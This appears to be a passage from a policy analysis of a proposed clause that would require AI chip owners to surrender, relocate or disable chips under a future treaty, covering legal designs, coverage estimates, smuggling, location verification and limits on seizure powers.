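The table applies five designs to the same 1,000 chips, assuming an American owner.

| Design | Legal risk | Public cost | Owner's incentive to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright surrender | High if the price is below market value | $18 million, or $22 million after a lawsuit | Weak, because the owner loses the machines and their income |
| Relocation with remote use | Moderate | Moving, downtime and hosting | Fairly strong, because the chips keep earning |
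| Government purchase option | Low if buyers can refuse it | $400,000 at the outset, plus $18 million if used | Depends on the price |
| Lease instead of sale | Low against the operator, higher against the lessor | Little until the trigger, then perhaps the lessor's loss | Mixed, because the operator has no resale value to protect but needs the computing |
| Deposit returned on compliance | Moderate, since a court may reject an excessive forfeit | Very low | Strong only if the deposit exceeds the gain from defiance |

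Relocation is cheap by comparison. If the chips rent for $2 an hour each, four weeks offline would cost the owner about $1.3 million, and the government could cover both that and the transport costs. The owner would then have much less reason to hide anything. But the owner would still own the chips and may want them back, so the clause also needs to give the government a power to buy them in cases such as a country's withdrawal from the treaty.

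With a purchase option, the government pays for a right that it may never use. A buyer who can refuse the offer has little basis to sue, but the total payments could be large. If American companies spent $300 billion a year on chips and the government paid them $400 for every $30,000 chip, it would spend $4 billion a year, most likely without ever using the right.

Leasing shifts the risk to the lessor. If an operator is paying off $30 million of chips over five years and the lease ends after two, the lessor still has $18 million to recover, ignoring interest. The lessor will charge higher rent from the start unless the government pays it or lets it lease the chips to an approved data center. Regulators would at least deal with a few large finance companies. They would still need the host government's cooperation, because legal title alone was not enough to recover the airliners in Russia.

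A deposit has to be large compared with what the owner could gain by defying the clause. In one case that Epoch AI lists, chips that cost about $50 million sold for $103 million on China's gray market. If the owner could get double the ordinary market value of $22 million, selling there would bring in $44 million, compared with $18 million for surrendering the chips. Forfeiting a $3 million deposit would hardly matter, and even if the owner were paid full market value for surrendering, the difference would still be $22 million. Deterrence would then have to come mainly from the risk of getting caught.

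Deposits make more sense for cheaper duties, such as filing reports, admitting inspectors and moving chips on time. If a company's capital cost it 10% a year and its deposit earned 4%, a $3 million deposit would cost it $180,000 a year. Many companies would accept that, especially if the government returned part of the money after each clean inspection. For a deposit under an export license, the government should return the interest too, since the law bans license fees.

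### How much of the chip stock would the clause cover?

Let *g* be the factor by which the world's stock of AI computing grows each year. If no chips retire, those that existed when the clause began make up *g*^(−*t*) of the stock after *t* years. The share sold under the clause is therefore 1 − *g*^(−*t*).

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) gives the latest estimate of *g*, 2.6. This is close to the growth in computing power sold each quarter, which *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) puts at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) gave an earlier estimate of 3.3 a year since 2022. The lowest row in the table is a hypothetical slump.

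| Yearly growth factor | Covered after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 70% | 91% | 97% |
| 2.6 | 62% | 85% | 94% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 56% | 70% |

These percentages are too reassuring, because the uncovered chips remain even as their share of the total shrinks. If the total grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 become 52 million by the end of 2026 and 135 million by the end of 2027. If the clause began in January 2028, the 15% still uncovered two years later would be those 135 million. Starting a year earlier would leave 52 million uncovered.

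A tiny fraction of the world's AI chips would be enough to break the treaty. Sixteen H100s could complete a banned training run in about two years, so 10,000 could do it in a little over a day. A clause that covered 99% of the world's chips would still leave more than enough for a secret training run, and governments would have to find the uncovered chips by other means.

The formula also assumes that every new chip in the world carries the clause. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. If only chips delivered in the United States carried the clause, it would cover about 61% of the world's stock after two years instead of 85%. Export licenses could raise that figure, but they would not cover the chips China makes for itself.

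If 9% of the older chips fail each year and are retired rather than repaired, the uncovered share after two years would be about 12% instead of 15%. The government could reduce that share far more by negotiating contracts with the five companies that own most of the chips, to put their existing chips under the clause. The companies would expect something in return, such as payment or faster permits for new data centers.

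### What can location checks prove?

Many of the chips that a government might want to call in have already disappeared. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. It estimates that the number of individual chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 was 466,000.

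Epoch AI's smuggling estimate combines two methods. The first starts with indictments and press reports about chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of gray-market dealers in China by the volume each one seems to sell. The first gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but both depend on guesses about the hidden part of the trade. Epoch AI's central guess is that authorities and journalists have detected a quarter of all smuggled chips.

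Malaysia seems to be a major route into China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces other chips to purchases by universities.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise about a report on chip tracking that he wrote with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. She cites an estimate that over 450,000 chips were smuggled in the same two years, with the combined computing power of one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The CSET team assessed whether physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation were verifiable, accurate,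 secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and a form of geolocation that uses pings met all four criteria.

In a ping check, a trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometers, because the signal has to travel there and back. A chip in Guangzhou, about 2,500 kilometers away, would need at least about 17 milliseconds. Checks from several servers narrow the area further. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that an owner who delays the reply only makes the chip look farther away.

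The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. The team still recommends inspections as a supplement, particularly for following up suspicious results.

A surrender clause needs the supplement because pings can locate a chip only to within tens to hundreds of miles, according to Burga. That is enough to show that a chip has not gone to China, but not to distinguish the approved facility near Kuala Lumpur from the owner's old building across town, so someone has to go there and check serial numbers.

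Officials also can't be sure why a chip has gone silent. An owner can easily take a chip offline, and Burga argues that officials would then at least know where to look. But at a 9% failure rate, about 90 of the company's 1,000 chips would go silent each year simply because they failed. The clause should require owners to keep dead chips for inspection, since otherwise an owner who sold a chip to a smuggler could claim that it broke.

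Tee and Happel note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an owner with physical access to a chip may also be able to extract its key. Another machine could then use the key to answer from the right place while the real chip ran elsewhere. They propose identifying each chip by small physical quirks in its hardware instead. Their method recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

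Even a perfect location check would not show what the chip is doing. An article in Tech Policy Press notes that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company's regional customers or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The article concludes that tracking is not feasible at scale. That seems too pessimistic about the ping method, which Burga says the latest chips can already support, but the point about use is correct. Before a treaty, regular pings would keep the registry accurate. Once the treaty took effect, inspectors would have to do most of the checking.

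Officials also need a record to compare pings with. CNAS (2025) proposed that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of every export, reexport and change of ownership of a controlled chip. Without such notices, officials might learn that a chip was still in Malaysia but not who now had to surrender it.

### Switching chips off instead of collecting them

If the Malaysian company refuses to ship its chips, the United States might prefer to disable them in place. A remote off switch works badly because the owner can disconnect the chip so that it never receives the command. Offline licensing avoids this problem. The chip runs only while it holds a valid digital license, and the owner must obtain a new one every few weeks or months. Without a new license, the chip stops working when the old one expires, even if the owner has disconnected it.

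*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) presents such licensing as an option for a future in which AI's risks justify it, or for dealings with less trusted actors. A milder version slows the connections between chips. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while many everyday uses need only a few chips, so a hospital could still use its chips to read scans. Burga's draft rule would let exporters qualify for looser limits with location checks after 60 days and with throttling after ten months, but he acknowledges that some of these features may take years of research to make secure.

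A single system with power over a great many computers would be a security risk. Whoever stole the signing key could keep smuggled chips running indefinitely. An attacker who took down the licensing server could stop lawful data centers in many countries at once. Longer licenses reduce the danger from an outage, but they also give an owner who refuses to surrender its chips more time to train a model.

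The loss of trust is already visible in China, where regulators confronted Nvidia in 2025 over an alleged shutdown feature in its H20 chip. American lawmakers are also wary of such features. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the bill as saying it does not require "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", so even if the bill passed, it would provide for location checks but not a shutdown mechanism.

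One way to reassure a host government is to let it issue licenses as well. Chips in Malaysia would then stop only if both Washington and Kuala Lumpur refused to renew their licenses. That would protect Malaysian hospitals from an American president acting alone, but Washington could no longer shut off the chips if the Malaysian government decided to keep them.

Disabling may not save the US government money either. An American owner whose chips are permanently disabled loses as much as one who hands them over, and Judge Smith has allowed a takings claim over an order to destroy bump stocks. A capable state might also find a way to revive the chips. So remote disabling is best used as a temporary measure, until inspectors arrive, against an owner who has missed the deadline.

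### Buying early and buying elsewhere

Companies might stock up before the rule starts, which would temporarily reduce coverage. If they brought forward a quarter of their first-year purchases, then at 2.6 times annual growth, coverage would be 46% instead of 62% after one year, and 79% instead of 85% after two.

Congress can limit a rush of early orders by covering every chip delivered after the date the bill is introduced, as it often does when it closes a tax loophole. Buyers would then know the terms while the bill was pending. They would also struggle to find many extra chips, since supply is already tight and manufacturers cannot raise output quickly. A bill that lawmakers discuss for years without passing is a harder problem, because each year of delay adds far more uncovered chips than any rush of early orders.

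Buyers might also switch suppliers. Burga warns that broad export restrictions encourage foreign companies to design American components out of their products. The price of the clause alone seems unlikely to cause this, because a loss of $400 on a $30,000 chip is small compared with the performance gap between that chip and the alternatives. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's Ascend chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center. But buyers who fear that Washington will cut them off may accept worse chips, and the clause would add to that fear. Terms that keep chips running in the host country should lose fewer customers than terms that send the chips to Texas.

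Switching can happen inside the United States too. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with the chipmaker Broadcom, and mostly uses them itself or rents out time on them. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. A clause only in Nvidia's sales contracts would cover none of them and give Google an advantage over its rivals. The duty should therefore apply to whoever takes delivery of an AI chip, whatever the brand.

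### A standing power to seize computers

The most serious objection is that a president who can declare an AI emergency and collect the country's most valuable computers could use that power against a company that had criticized him, or hand the chips to the military. The threat alone might be enough to extract favors. Nvidia and AMD's 15% revenue share shows how much companies will concede to officials who control their licenses.

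A narrow trigger, such as a treaty that the Senate has approved, would remove much of this danger because officials could not easily invent one as a pretext. If the law also allows an emergency trigger, it should define the emergency by facts that a court can check, and the declaration should lapse after 30 days unless both houses of Congress approve it. Orders should cover every owner above a size threshold so that officials cannot single out one company.

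Judicial review is harder to arrange, because an owner who keeps unmonitored chips throughout a lawsuit could finish a training run before the judge rules. The clause could therefore require the owner to admit monitors or move the chips at once, but bar the government from taking title until a court confirmed that the trigger had occurred and that the order treated similar owners alike. The court would have to rule within a few weeks. A wrongly targeted owner would lose those weeks of normal operation and could claim compensation.

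The law should also forbid the government from using the chips for its own work. Without that rule, the Defense Department could gain from an emergency by getting chips worth $22 million for $18 million. Paying full market value would remove that gain, which is another argument against a deep discount.

Finally, the power should expire after a set period, perhaps five years, unless Congress votes to renew it. Leaving renewal to the president would be a weak limit. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors have renewed it every year. An expiry date does carry risks, because a company might wait for the law to lapse, and a treaty could arrive just afterwards. Congress could reduce these risks by keeping the duty in force for chips already sold under the clause while it debated renewal, for a year at most.
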